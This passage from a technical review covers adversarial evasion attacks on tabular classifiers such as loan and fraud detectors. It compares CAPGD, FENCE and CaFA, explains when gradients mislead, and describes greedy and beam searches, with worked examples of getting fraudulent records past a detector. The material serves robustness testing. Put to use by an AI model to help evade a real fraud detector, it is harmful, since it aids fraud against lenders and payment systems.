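Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with CPGD and with LowProFool, an earlier gradient attack on tabular data. LowProFool, introduced in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), tries to fool the classifier while mostly changing features that a human checker would consider unimportant. It measures importance by how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome, according to *TabAttackBench* (2025). In its original tests, it succeeded less often than DeepFool, a standard attack from image research, but its changes were harder to notice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), however, found its changes the most noticeable of the three attacks it tested that have no fixed budget. LowProFool was designed for continuous features and ignores relations between fields, so it is a weak baseline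 for data like LCLD.

The table gives robust accuracy on LCLD for five neural networks. The last four columns come from an ablation study in which Simonetto and colleagues removed one part of CAPGD at a time. LowProFool is not in the table because it had no effect on four of the networks and lowered TabTransformer's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | No repair | No random start | No original start | No adaptive step |
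|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.7 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 33.1 | 7.3 |

CPGD didn't get a single loan past any of these networks, while CAPGD reduced the accuracy of three of them to below 7%. Removing any one part of CAPGD weakened it, but no single part explains its success. Without repair, for example, it still reduced RLN's accuracy to 5.3%.

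Repair made a clear difference only on LCLD. On the phishing addresses and the intensive-care data, the attack did about as well without it. Most rules for phishing addresses are conditions such as "the host name is no longer than the full address", which the repair step doesn't handle. On those two datasets, the adaptive step size mattered most. Without it, TabNet's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data was 42.3% instead of 10.2%.

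Simonetto and colleagues did not test the attack without momentum, so momentum's contribution is unknown. Removing one of the two starting points also halves the number of attempts, so part of the benefit of the random start may come simply from trying twice.

Across all four datasets and five networks, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records that CPGD and LowProFool both missed. It also succeeded on all 132 records where CPGD succeeded and all 3 where LowProFool did. These totals count a record once for each network it fooled. None of the three attacks fooled any network on the botnet data.

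A poor result from one gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that gradient attacks in general fail on data with such rules. In the 2021 paper, CPGD reached 9.85% on LCLD, while an evolutionary search reached 97.48%. CAPGD used the same kind of information and the same penalties as CPGD, but did far better because it took better steps and repaired its records.

### Updating linked fields together

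*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) enforces relations between features without penalties. It groups linked features into families and chooses one representative for each. At every iteration, the attack selects the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes the representative along its own gradient and recalculates the other members from it. If the result exceeds the perturbation limit, the attack halves the change until the record is within the limit. In the loan example, the loan amount could be the representative, and the instalment would be recalculated from it. Every intermediate record obeys the rules, so the final record needs no repair.

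They tested this on a private dataset of malicious web domains, whose features include the number of connections to a domain and the average per machine. A standard attack by Carlini and Wagner, designed for images, produced an impossible record. It had one machine and 233.56 connections in total but an average of 59.94 per machine, although the total and the average must be equal when there is only one machine.

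FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of 412 malicious domains at an $L_2$ distance of 20. Choosing the features at random lowered the success rate to 91.7%, and also choosing the size of each change at random lowered it to 57%. On this data, the gradient was more useful for deciding how to change a feature than for deciding which feature to change. Running Carlini and Wagner's attack first and then correcting the linked fields worked on only 2 of the 412 domains.

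Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a network trained on botnet traffic from CTU-13 and succeeded on 99% of the records at a distance of 16. Simonetto and colleagues later reused these traffic features in their own tests, where CPGD and CAPGD both failed completely. The results aren't directly comparable, because the networks were different and Simonetto and colleagues allowed a distance of only 0.5 in the 2024 tests. But Chernikova and Oprea's result shows that a gradient attack can succeed under this type of rule.

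The main drawback is that someone has to define the families, the representatives and the update rules for each new dataset, although Chernikova and Oprea say that many of the update rules can be reused. According to the 2021 paper, the published code is too closely tied to botnet data for use elsewhere. A change can also obey the rules and still be impractical. In one successful record, FENCE raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616, which an attacker could achieve only by registering a domain and waiting. Chernikova and Oprea note that a tester can hold this feature constant if changing it is too difficult.

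### Learning the rules from the data

Both approaches need someone to write the rules down. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, instead extract them from the training data with a method from database research. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never hold together for any pair of records. For loans, such a constraint could be

$$\neg\big(r=r'\;\wedge\;n=n'\;\wedge\;L>L'\;\wedge\;I<I'\big)$$

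Under this mined rule, if two loans have the same interest rate and term, the larger one can't have the smaller instalment. If a genuine loan of 10,000 dollars has an instalment of 332.14, the rule excludes a loan of 11,000 at the same rate and term with an instalment of 320. But it allows an instalment of 350, which is also wrong, so a mined rule can be much looser than the formula it approximates.

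CaFA then attacks in two stages. The first, TabPGD, is a projected gradient attack adapted to tables. It scales each step to the feature's range, limits numeric changes to a thirtieth of that range, and rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients from all iterations so far and switches to the category with the largest total, so the encoding always represents a real category. An optional extension repeats the attack, freezing the least useful feature each time, to change fewer features.

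In the second stage, a logic solver changes as few fields as possible to make the record satisfy the mined rules. On a dataset of phishing pages, this raised the share of records that satisfied the rules from 19.4% to 88.5%, but lowered the share that fooled the network from 99.8% to 78.5%. The share that did both rose from 19.3% to 67.0%.

The next table shows the share of attacked records that both fooled a simple neural network and obeyed the mined rules. The CaFA results are for the version without the optional extension.

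| Data | Plain projected gradient | Plain, then solver | CPGD | CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 0.3% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 4.9% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 28.4% |
| Census incomes | 3.5% | 8.5% | 25.4% | 32.5% |

CaFA beat CPGD, but CPGD is again a weak gradient attack, and Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test CAPGD. They also ran the plain attack and CPGD with a distance limit of 100 and a step size of 1, which are much coarser settings than CaFA's, although they say they chose each attack's settings to maximize its valid successes.

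The success of solver correction seems to depend heavily on the attack that runs before it. It achieved nothing in the 2021 tests and little after the plain attack here, but a lot after TabPGD. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute this partly to TabPGD breaking fewer relations, which leaves the solver less to change.

The mined rules are imperfect. On the bank data, 11.7% of genuine test records broke at least one of them. When Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately made records invalid, the rules caught 75.1% of them. "Valid" in the table therefore means that a record passed an approximate check.

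In a small test on 11 real phishing pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn the altered feature values back into working pages by hand, and succeeded for up to about 55% of them. Including the mined rules worked no better than just keeping the number of changed features low, because the rules had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different types of link.

For loans, a tester can write down the instalment formula and doesn't need to mine rules from the data. Mining is more attractive for a dataset with anonymised features, like CCFD, but the anonymity would also make it hard to tell whether the mined rules were real.

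## When the gradient misleads

CPGD had a usable gradient on the loan data, but its steps were too small to make good use of it. An attack can also take steps of a sensible size and fail because the gradient poorly indicates which changes would work. This can happen in at least six ways, which need different remedies.

### A category change is a jump

Suppose a detector reads one feature with the categories A, B and C, encoded as a one-hot block, and computes

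$$z=1-0.6\,B-4\max(0,\;C-0.5)$$

A fraudulent record in category A has B = C = 0 and a logit of 1, so the detector flags it. The derivative of the logit is −0.6 for B and 0 for C, because the last term stays at zero until C exceeds 0.5. The HotFlip estimate therefore predicts that switching to B lowers the logit by 0.6 and switching to C leaves it unchanged. An attacker who relies on this estimate switches to B, which lowers the logit to 0.4, and the detector still flags the record. Switching to C would have lowered the logit to 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, and the record would have passed.

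The gradient is correct here, because raising C from 0 to 0.01 does nothing, but a category change raises C all the way to 1. Any hidden neuron that stays off until its input is large enough can produce this shape. The full effect of the switch equals the average derivative along the line from A to C. The derivative is 0 over the first half, which is the only part the gradient at A describes, and −4 over the second, so the full effect is −2.

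A tester can detect the problem by comparing the estimated and actual logit for each change. The simplest remedy is to test every category exactly, which takes two forward passes in this example. The shortlist methods are partly protected because they use the gradient to choose a feature and then test all its values. They would find C as long as B's derivative put the feature on the shortlist. If B had no effect either, the feature's whole gradient would be zero and the shortlist would probably leave it out.

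Random restarts help only if they reach far enough. No starting point within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 has C above 0.5, so the derivative for C is zero at every such point. Exact tests of single changes can also fail when two changes work only in combination, but greedy search fails in that case too.

### Saturation

Many attacks raise the cross-entropy loss instead of lowering the logit directly. For a fraudulent record, the gradient of this loss is the logit's gradient multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted fraud probability. When $p$ is 0.9999 (a logit of about 9.2), this factor is only 0.0001 in size, so adding a fixed multiple of the gradient barely changes the record. Rescaling the gradient to length 1 solves this unless the gradient is exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1+e^{-z}$ rounds to exactly 1 once the logit $z$ exceeds about 16.6, so a program that computes $p$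 first and then $1-p$ gets a gradient of zero.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this in undefended two-class image models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, a ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "empty". The probability of "empty" was so small that it rounded to zero, and so did the gradient. A similar-looking image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which left a tiny but usable gradient. When the researchers attacked 1,000 correctly classified bubbles on a ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks, every one had a zero gradient at the first step.

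They then compared two objectives in APGD, the image attack from which CAPGD takes its adaptive steps. Against a ResNet-20 trained on harder examples, the cross-entropy version did worse with more freedom, leaving robust accuracy at 16.8% with the smallest budget but 64.4% with one that allowed any change to any pixel. The version that used the difference between the two logits reduced robust accuracy to 0% at every budget. The two objectives gave almost the same results on the linear model and on CaiT, a transformer, so saturation doesn't affect every network.

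For a fraud detector with a single output, the remedy is to minimize the logit, whose gradient does not shrink as the detector becomes more confident. Random starts are less reliable, because the new starting points can have zero gradients too. It is unclear how often fraud detectors reach such extreme logits, but a tester can find out by printing the logits and the gradient's size at the first step.

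### Rounding back to real categories

An attack that allows fractional category values can find a solution that works only with those fractions. Suppose an attack on the same detector keeps each entry between 0 and 1 but doesn't make the block sum to 1. It might arrive at A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0.9. The logit is then 1 − 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.2, so the detector passes the record. But rounding to B, the largest entry, brings the logit back up to 0.4.

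Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much rounding can weaken an attack. They attacked a network-intrusion classifier with two numeric and two categorical features, then kept only the largest entry in each one-hot block and rounded whole-number features.

| Attack | Goal | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
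|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | any wrong class | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump | "harmless" | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack | any wrong class | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Boundary Attack | "harmless" | 100% | 12.2% |

This is evidence only about rounding, since the classifier consists of decision trees and neither attack uses a gradient. It is also an extreme case, because nothing kept the unrounded attacks near real categories, and HopSkipJump produced one-hot entries as high as 247,739. A2PM, another attack in the same test, works with predefined categories and combinations of categories. It changed 89.2% of the predictions, so the classifier was easy to fool with real categories. Silva and colleagues suggest that future attacks enforce validity at each step instead of converting an invalid record at the end.

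Rounding at every step can also stall the attack. If a customer's transaction count is 5 and each step lowers it by 0.3, rounding returns it to 5 every time. The usual solution is to keep an unrounded copy of the record. The attack computes the gradient at the rounded record and applies the step to the unrounded copy, as if rounding had no effect on the derivative. After two steps, the count in the copy is 4.4, which rounds to 4.

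This technique, called the straight-through estimator, does not solve the jump problem. It computes gradients only at real categories, and the derivative for C is zero at both A and B, so an attack that starts from A would never find C. PCAA's final sampling of real records is more likely to find C because it can draw it by chance.

### Features on different scales

A derivative is a rate per unit, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose the logit falls by 0.002 for each dollar cut from the amount and by 0.3 for each transaction removed from the customer's recent history. The raw gradient makes the transaction count look 150 times as important. But if the attacker can cut the amount by 400 dollars and the count by only 1, changing the amount lowers the logit more, by 0.8 compared with 0.3.

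Plain gradient steps make the distortion worse. If the detector took the amount in cents instead of dollars, its decisions would be identical, but the derivative would be 100 times smaller. A step proportional to the derivative would also be 100 times smaller, and it would be measured in cents rather than dollars, so the change in money would be 10,000 times smaller.

Rescaling each feature by its standard deviation reduces this effect without removing it. With standard deviations of 200 dollars and 2 transactions, the rates become 0.4 and 0.6, and the count still looks better. In a one-hot encoding, a category that appears in 1% of records has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching to it moves the rescaled entry by about 10 units. An attacker who treats the switch as a change of 1 underestimates that entry's effect tenfold.

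Under an $L_\infty$ budget, attacks often use only the sign of each derivative and move every feature by the same amount. The derivative's size then has no effect, but the feature scaling still determines how many dollars one step represents.

The remedy is to rank whole changes, or their effect per dollar, as coordinate attacks do, and then confirm the best candidates with forward passes. A tester can check for the problem by rerunning the attack with different units and the same real-world budget. If the attack picks different features, the scaling is influencing the result. None of the comparisons above isolates this effect, so its importance for fraud detectors is unknown.

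### Evasion against validity

An attack that adds penalties for broken rules follows the sum of two gradients, and the sum can point away from a record that both evades the detector and obeys the rules. Suppose a lender offers only 36- or 60-month terms, leaving the instalment aside for now. A record with a 36-month term has a logit of 2, and each extra month lowers it by 0.1. Switching to 60 months lowers the logit to −0.4, which is enough to evade the detector.

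When a feature must take one of a list of permitted values, the penalty is usually the distance to the nearest one. Between the permitted values of 36 and 60 months, the penalty rises by 1 per month up to 48 and then falls by 1 per month. Just above 36, an extra month lowers the logit by 0.1 but raises the penalty by 1, so small gradient steps lead back to 36. If each extra month lowered the logit by 1 instead, the two effects would cancel and the gradient would be zero between 36 and 48.

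With a weaker penalty of 0.05 per month, the attack moves from 36 months past 48, but it also overshoots 60 because the logit gradient still outweighs the penalty there. It continues to 61, 62 and so on, and ends at an invalid term unless a range limit stops it. Starting at 50 months with the original penalty would have worked, because both gradients then lead to 60 and the penalty stops the attack there. Treating the term as a category and testing 60 directly is simpler still.

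Attacks are more likely to get stuck in this way under some kinds of rule than others. If every rule is linear and all must hold, the sum of the penalties is convex, so it has no separate valleys where an attack could get stuck. Lists of permitted values, "either-or" rules and non-linear formulas can make the sum non-convex, and Simonetto and colleagues noted in 2023 that satisfying such rules can be a non-convex or even non-differentiable problem. Their LCLD data has three linear relations and seven non-linear ones. Half of the 14 relations in the phishing data are conditions of the form "if $a>0$ then $b>0$".

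Gradient attacks fail on the botnet data even though the relations there are linear, so the shape of the rules can't be the whole explanation. The pull towards misclassification could still keep an attack among invalid records, and large steps could repeatedly jump over the valid region.

Saturation can also make the penalties outweigh the cross-entropy term. If the detector assigns fraud a probability of 99.99%, the cross-entropy gradient is only a ten-thousandth of the logit's gradient, while the penalty gradients don't shrink. Rescaling the combined gradient doesn't change their relative sizes. Attacking the logit directly avoids this imbalance, although the penalties may still need different weights.

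A tester can recognize this cause by counting how many final records are valid, how many evade the detector, and how many do both. High counts for the first two and a low count for the third suggest a conflict. The angle between the two gradients is a more direct measure, since gradients close to 180 degrees apart work against each other. The remedies are a repair step and more than one starting point, which helped CAPGD, or a search that considers only valid records.

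### Gradient masking by a defence or an architecture

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradient is useless to an attacker even though changes that would fool the model exist. Saturation is one form of it, but most research on masking concerns defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that had been accepted at a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, under the conditions in which each defence was claimed to be robust.

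They distinguish three mechanisms, all of which could occur in a fraud detector.

In the first, called shattered gradients, the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, or arithmetic errors make the derivative wrong. Suppose a detector rounds every amount to the nearest 10 dollars before it enters the network. The derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, even though lowering a payment from 96 to 94 dollars changes the network's input from 100 to 90. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator is the simplest case. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes worked far less well or not at all.

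Randomness can also hide the gradient. If the detector adds noise to a record before scoring it, the gradient from a single run reflects that particular noise. The attacker can average over many random draws $t$, because

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big]$$

In the third case, the defence passes the input through a long loop, such as one that repeatedly "cleans" it before classification. Differentiating through many iterations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can instead write the input as a function of new variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the input unchanged, and compute the gradient with respect to those variables.

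Gradient masking can be unintentional. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that masking is stronger in binarized networks, which makes them appear robust even though stronger attacks can still fool them. A network can also learn during training to produce gradients that point in the wrong direction, which has a similar effect.

### Truthful and misleading zeros in STG and TabNet

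A zero derivative is misleading if a larger permitted change to the feature would affect the logit, as with C. If no permitted change would, the zero is accurate. Two of the networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested on loan data select which features to use, and their designs could plausibly produce different kinds of zero.

Suppose a network multiplies feature $x_j$ by a weight $m_j$ before using it. The derivative of the product is

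$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\big(m_j(x)\,x_j\big)=m_j(x)+x_j\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_j}$$

STG learns gates that select features during training. If a gate ends up fixed at zero, both terms are zero for every record. The zero gradient is accurate because the network ignores the feature, so a search cannot exploit that feature either.

TabNet uses attention to choose features in several steps, and the choice depends on the record. If a feature's attention weight is exactly zero for this record and all nearby ones, both terms are again zero. These zeros are misleading if a larger change to the record would give the feature a positive weight. However, a zero weight doesn't guarantee a zero derivative for the whole network, because the feature may also influence the weights of other features.

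These explanations are hypotheses, and the published results only partly support them. On LCLD, CAPGD left STG's robust accuracy at 55.5%, while two search attacks left it at 55.4% and 53.0%. The results would be this similar if the zero gradients were accurate. But on the phishing data, CAPGD left STG at 72.6% while an evolutionary search left it at 58.2%, so the gradient attack missed successful changes that the search found.

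Simonetto and colleagues provide good evidence that TabNet does not generally mask its gradient. CAPGD reduced TabNet's robust accuracy to below 20% on three of the four datasets, and it would have failed on these if sparse attention always hid the gradient. It failed only on the botnet data, where search reduced the same architecture's robust accuracy to 0%. Attention could have produced misleading zeros in the gradient on those records, but the validity rules or saturation could also be responsible.

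To test this directly, a tester could take a feature with a zero derivative, try all of its permitted values and record the logit, then repeat this after making random valid changes to other features. This would take little compute. If the feature's gate in STG is closed, changing the feature should never change the logit, whereas a closed attention weight in TabNet should sometimes open as the other features change.

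Little or no published work seems to test tabular networks for masking in this way. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which introduces a gradient-free attack, describes systematic robustness tests of transformer-based tabular models as scarce. Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 gradient attacks in their review adapt methods from image research, where masking has repeatedly made weak defences look strong.

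### Checking a failed attack

The standard diagnostics for a misleading gradient come from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences. These diagnostics assume that the attacker has the gradient and can easily return an altered input to the permitted region. The second assumption often fails for tabular data, so the same warning signs can have other causes.

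| Check | Warning sign | Other possible cause with validity rules |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | single-step attack beats multi-step attack | later steps break rules |
| More restarts | success keeps rising | valid regions are separate |
| Larger budget | success falls, or never reaches 100% | fixed fields prevent evasion, or the larger region needs more steps |
| Random sampling | finds successes the gradient attack missed | sampler produces valid records, gradient attack doesn't |
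| Gradient-free attack | beats the gradient attack | search handles the rules better |

The first check is meaningful only if the attack runs for enough steps. In slides on the 2018 paper, Athalye and Carlini (2018) recommend more than 100 iterations, perhaps even 1,000. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), ten iterations, each a tenth of the budget in size, are unlikely to find the strongest attack. CAPGD also uses ten, although its first steps are much larger. Simonetto and colleagues raised this to 100 in an attack that runs CAPGD first and then an evolutionary search on the records where CAPGD failed, and robust accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. The search may have hidden some of the improvement, since it can succeed on records where the longer gradient attack would also have succeeded.

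*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign, a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and a strong one. This suggests that the gradient at the original input points in an unhelpful direction. The gap is weaker evidence for tabular data, because one step may break rules that later steps could satisfy.

Even without severe masking, restarting the attack on each input from several random points can raise the success rate by 10% or more, according to *On Adaptive Attacks*.

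The budget check needs the most reinterpretation for fraud detectors. An image attack with no limit should always succeed because it can replace the whole picture, but a fraud attack with no limit still can't change fixed fields. If the detector relies on those fields, even a perfect attack may fail, in which case a robust accuracy above zero is correct.

A fall in success with a larger budget is a clearer sign of a problem with the attack, because every record allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. In the combined attack on LCLD, robust accuracy rose from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG when the $L_2$ budget rose from 1 to 5. The attack must have missed records that it had found with the smaller budget. It had the same number of steps to search a much larger region, which may explain the result without masking.

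Athalye and colleagues reason that an attacker with full access to the network can do everything that an attacker without the gradient can, so if a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, this suggests that the gradient is misleading. But when records must satisfy validity rules, a gradient attack can also lose because it ends on invalid records, even if the detector's gradient is good.

This effect can be large. On LCLD, adding CAPGD's repair step lowered TabNet's robust accuracy from 30.4% to 6.3%, with the same network and gradient. Under the evolutionary search, it was 0.8%. A tester who compared that search only with CAPGD without repair might have blamed TabNet's gradient for the gap, most of which the repair step closes.

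To separate the two causes, a tester can rerun both attacks without the validity rules, keeping the same budget and fixed fields. If the gradient attack now does as well as the search, the rules are the likely cause. If the search still wins by a wide margin, the tester should check for saturation, jumps or masking. The altered records are useless as examples of real fraud, but they help explain why the gradient attack failed.

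A successful record from the search also allows a more precise test. The tester moves in small steps along the straight line from the original record to the successful one, measuring the logit, its derivative along the line and the penalties at each step. In the example with A, B and C, the derivative would be zero up to the halfway point and −4 after it, which identifies a jump. If the logit falls steadily but the penalties rise in the middle, as they do between 36 and 60 months, the gradient is sound and the rules are blocking the path.

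## Searching a graph of possible changes

The earlier record with 20 categorical features, each with 9 alternative values, has only 180 possible single changes, so a computer can easily test them all. Changing 3 features at once gives 831,060 possible altered records, because there are 1,140 ways to choose the features and 9³ = 729 ways to fill them. A search-based attack therefore needs a rule for deciding which combinations to test. One approach treats the attack as finding a route through a graph, so it can use route-planning algorithms and some of the proofs that come with them.

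### Records as nodes, changes as edges

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) defines a "transformation graph". Each node is a valid record, and each edge is a permitted change from one record to another, with a cost. The attacker starts at the original fraudulent record and looks for a low-cost path to a record that the detector accepts. Kireev and colleagues use an edge to join any two records that differ in exactly one feature, and they add up the costs of changing different features. For the IEEE-CIS payments, they estimate that changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20.

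Impossible records have no node, so the search needs neither penalties nor a final correction. But edges that change one feature at a time don't work for linked fields. In the earlier loan example, changing either the loan or the instalment alone gives an impossible record, so no edge leads to the larger loan with its matching instalment. A tester can fix this by having each edge represent one decision by the borrower and change every field that follows from it. The graph of Kulynych and colleagues allows this because whoever builds it decides what counts as a single transformation.

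### Best-first search step by step

The full graph is usually too big to store, so the program generates a record's neighbours only when it needs them. It keeps a queue of records to examine and a "closed set" of records it has already examined. The version of Kireev and colleagues works as follows:

1. Put the original record in the queue.
2. Take the record with the lowest score out of the queue. Skip it if it is in the closed set, and otherwise add it to that set.
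3. If the detector passes the record, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise expand the record, which means generating all its neighbours.
5. Discard neighbours that are in the closed set or cost more than the budget allows. Score the others and add them to the queue.
6. Go back to step 2, or report failure if the queue is empty.

The cost in step 5 is the cost of changing the original record directly into the new one. If the search tries one card type and later replaces it with another, the attacker pays only for the final card.

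The closed set saves a lot of work because many routes lead to the same record. Three changes, for example, can be made in six orders. Kulynych and colleagues describe a toy detector with two features, each of which can move up or down by one, so every record has four neighbours. In up to 30 moves, each feature can shift by at most 30 in either direction, so the search can reach at most 61² = 3,721 different records. Kulynych and colleagues use a bound of 4³⁰ records, which counts routes instead, and they calculate that a full search would take 36 years at a nanosecond per record.

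### How the scoring rule changes the search

Changing the score or the queue size turns the same loop into a different algorithm. In the table, $g(t)$ is the total cost of reaching record $t$ from the original, and $h(t)$ estimates the remaining cost of evading the detector.

| Algorithm | Score (lowest first) | Records kept in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | $g(t)$ | all |
| A* | $g(t)+h(t)$ | all |
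| Weighted A* | $g(t)+\varepsilon h(t)$, with $\varepsilon>1$ | all |
| Greedy best-first search | $h(t)$ | all |
| Beam search | any of these, or the logit | the best $B$ |
| Greedy search | any of these, or the logit | the best one |

Both papers print the cost of the last edge instead of the $g(t)$ shown in the table. If the search followed this literally, it would rank a chain of twenty 1-dollar changes ahead of a single 2-dollar change, so it could miss the cheapest solution.

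Beam search can also work in layers. At each step it expands all the records it has kept, pools their neighbours and keeps the best $B$ of those, so all records in a layer have the same number of changes. A single shared queue instead ranks records with one change against records with two.

### Universal Greedy

Kireev and colleagues call their own attack Universal Greedy. It keeps only one record in the queue and scores a move from $v$ to $t$ by

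$$s(v,t)=\frac{p(t)-p(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

where $p$ is the fraud probability and $c(v,t)$ the cost of the change. The lowest score belongs to the change that reduces the fraud probability most per dollar.

Say a payment has a fraud probability of 0.90. Changing the email domain would lower it to 0.84, changing the device type to 0.88 and changing the card type to 0.40. The reductions per dollar are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.025, so the attack changes the email domain first, even though only changing the card type would get the payment past the detector. If it then changes the device type and finally the card type, it spends $20.30, when changing the card type alone would have cost $20.

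With a budget of exactly $20, this order makes the attack fail, because spending 20 cents on the email domain leaves too little for the card. This can't happen at the fixed budgets Kireev and colleagues used for IEEE-CIS, which were $1, $3, $10 and $30. The first three are too small for a new card, and $30 covers all three changes. The same failure could happen in a test with more features and a wider range of prices.

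Using the probability instead of the logit also affects the ranking. At a logit of 4, a $1 change that lowers the logit by 1 reduces the probability by about 0.03. A $3 change that lowers the logit by 2.5 reduces it by about 0.16, or 0.055 per dollar. The $3 change therefore ranks higher by probability, even though the $1 change lowers the logit more per dollar. If a very confident detector returns a probability of exactly 1 for every candidate, all the scores are zero and the search can't rank the candidates.

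### A local optimum

Greedy search has a more basic weakness, which is that it misses changes that help only in combination. Consider three features $u$, $v$ and $w$ that can each be 0 or 1 and start at 0, with

$$z=1+u+v-4uv-0.2w$$

The attacker may make at most two changes. $u$ and $v$ could be two country fields that look suspicious if they differ, so changing only one raises the logit, while changing both lowers it.

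| Features changed | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| $w$ | 0.8 |
| $u$ or $v$ | 2 |
| $w$ and either $u$ or $v$ | 1.8 |
| $u$ and $v$ | −1 |

Plain greedy search changes $w$, the only feature that lowers the logit by itself. Any second change then raises the logit to 1.8, so the attack fails. A layer-by-layer beam of width 3 keeps all three one-change records. When it expands the record with $u$ changed, it finds the record with both $u$ and $v$ changed, which has a logit of −1. Width 2 would also be enough, because the beam only needs to keep one of the two records in which $u$ or $v$ is changed.

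The gradient at the start is (1, 1, −0.2), so it also points to $w$. Its estimates for single changes are exact here because the logit is linear in each feature separately. So testing single changes exactly, which solved the earlier example with categories A, B and C, doesn't help.

### Ways out and what they cost

To find two changes to the record with 180 options, greedy search makes 180 + 171 = 351 tests, and a beam of width 3 makes up to 180 + 3 × 171 = 693. The width needed depends on how many harmless changes rank above the useful ones. If 50 single changes rank above either change in a successful pair, the beam needs a width of 51 and up to 8,901 tests.

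*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) shows this weakness of greedy search in systems that infer a program from examples, some of which the attacker corrupts. With a budget of two edits, greedy search found none of the attacks that exact search found, because the first edit often seemed to have no effect until the second was made. Beam search with a width of 32 matched exact search.

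Widening the beam often gains much less. In one test on text classifiers in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), increasing the width from 4 to 8 raised the average number of queries from 2,857 to 5,546, but the success rate only from 42.0% to 42.7%. On IEEE-CIS with a $10 budget, Kireev and colleagues got the same success rate with widths of 1, 10 and 100, and the widest beam achieved less than a fifth as much success per unit of time. Their attacker could change only three features, so there were few combinations for greedy search to miss.

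If the queue keeps every candidate, the search can backtrack to $u$ after the routes through $w$ fail. With the logit as the score, it examines $w$ and both combinations with $w$ before it expands $u$ or $v$. By the time it finds the solution, it has tested all seven records that the budget allows. In general, backtracking can take as much computation as an exhaustive search, and the queue uses a lot of memory.

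Universal Greedy has a limited form of backtracking. It continues even when every available change makes the score worse, and it can reverse an earlier change, while the closed set stops it from looping. If the three changes in the example cost the same, it succeeds by trying $w$, then $w$ with $u$ (or $v$, which ties), then $u$ alone, then $u$ with $v$. With three harmless features like $w$ instead of one, it would eventually reach a record whose permitted neighbours are all closed, and fail.

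Greedy search succeeds if it starts with $u$ or $v$ already changed, so an attacker can restart it from random first changes. If a record has 180 possible single changes and only one pair works, a random first change has a 1 in 90 chance of being half of that pair. About 62 restarts give an even chance of success, and testing every possible second change after each restart takes about 10,600 tests in total.

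A gradient attack that allows fractional values can also benefit from a restart. If it restarts at $u=v=0.3$, the derivative for each feature is 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the attack now moves towards changing both.

**Testing pairs.** Testing all 15,390 pairs will find any pair that works, but it takes about 86 times as many tests as all the single changes and can still miss a set of three. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, reduce the number of tests by selecting the five words with the largest gradients and testing all combinations of replacements for them. This method would find the solution in the $u$, $v$, $w$ example even if it selected only two features, because the derivatives for $u$ and $v$ are large, although they have the wrong sign. But for five features with 9 alternatives each,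 there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations in every round.

Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, replacing up to 20% of the words in each text. Their method succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for greedy search. The rates were 45.3% and 24.9% on spam emails, and 55.9% and 45.0% on Yelp reviews. Their method also took roughly a quarter of the time greedy search did. These results don't show how common such pairs are, because the network's output was partly random. Lei and colleagues suggest that the effect of replacing five words was easier to distinguish from this noise than that of replacing one.

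Evolutionary searches take yet another approach and keep a varied population of records, including some that currently score badly.

### When a search can prove that its answer is the cheapest

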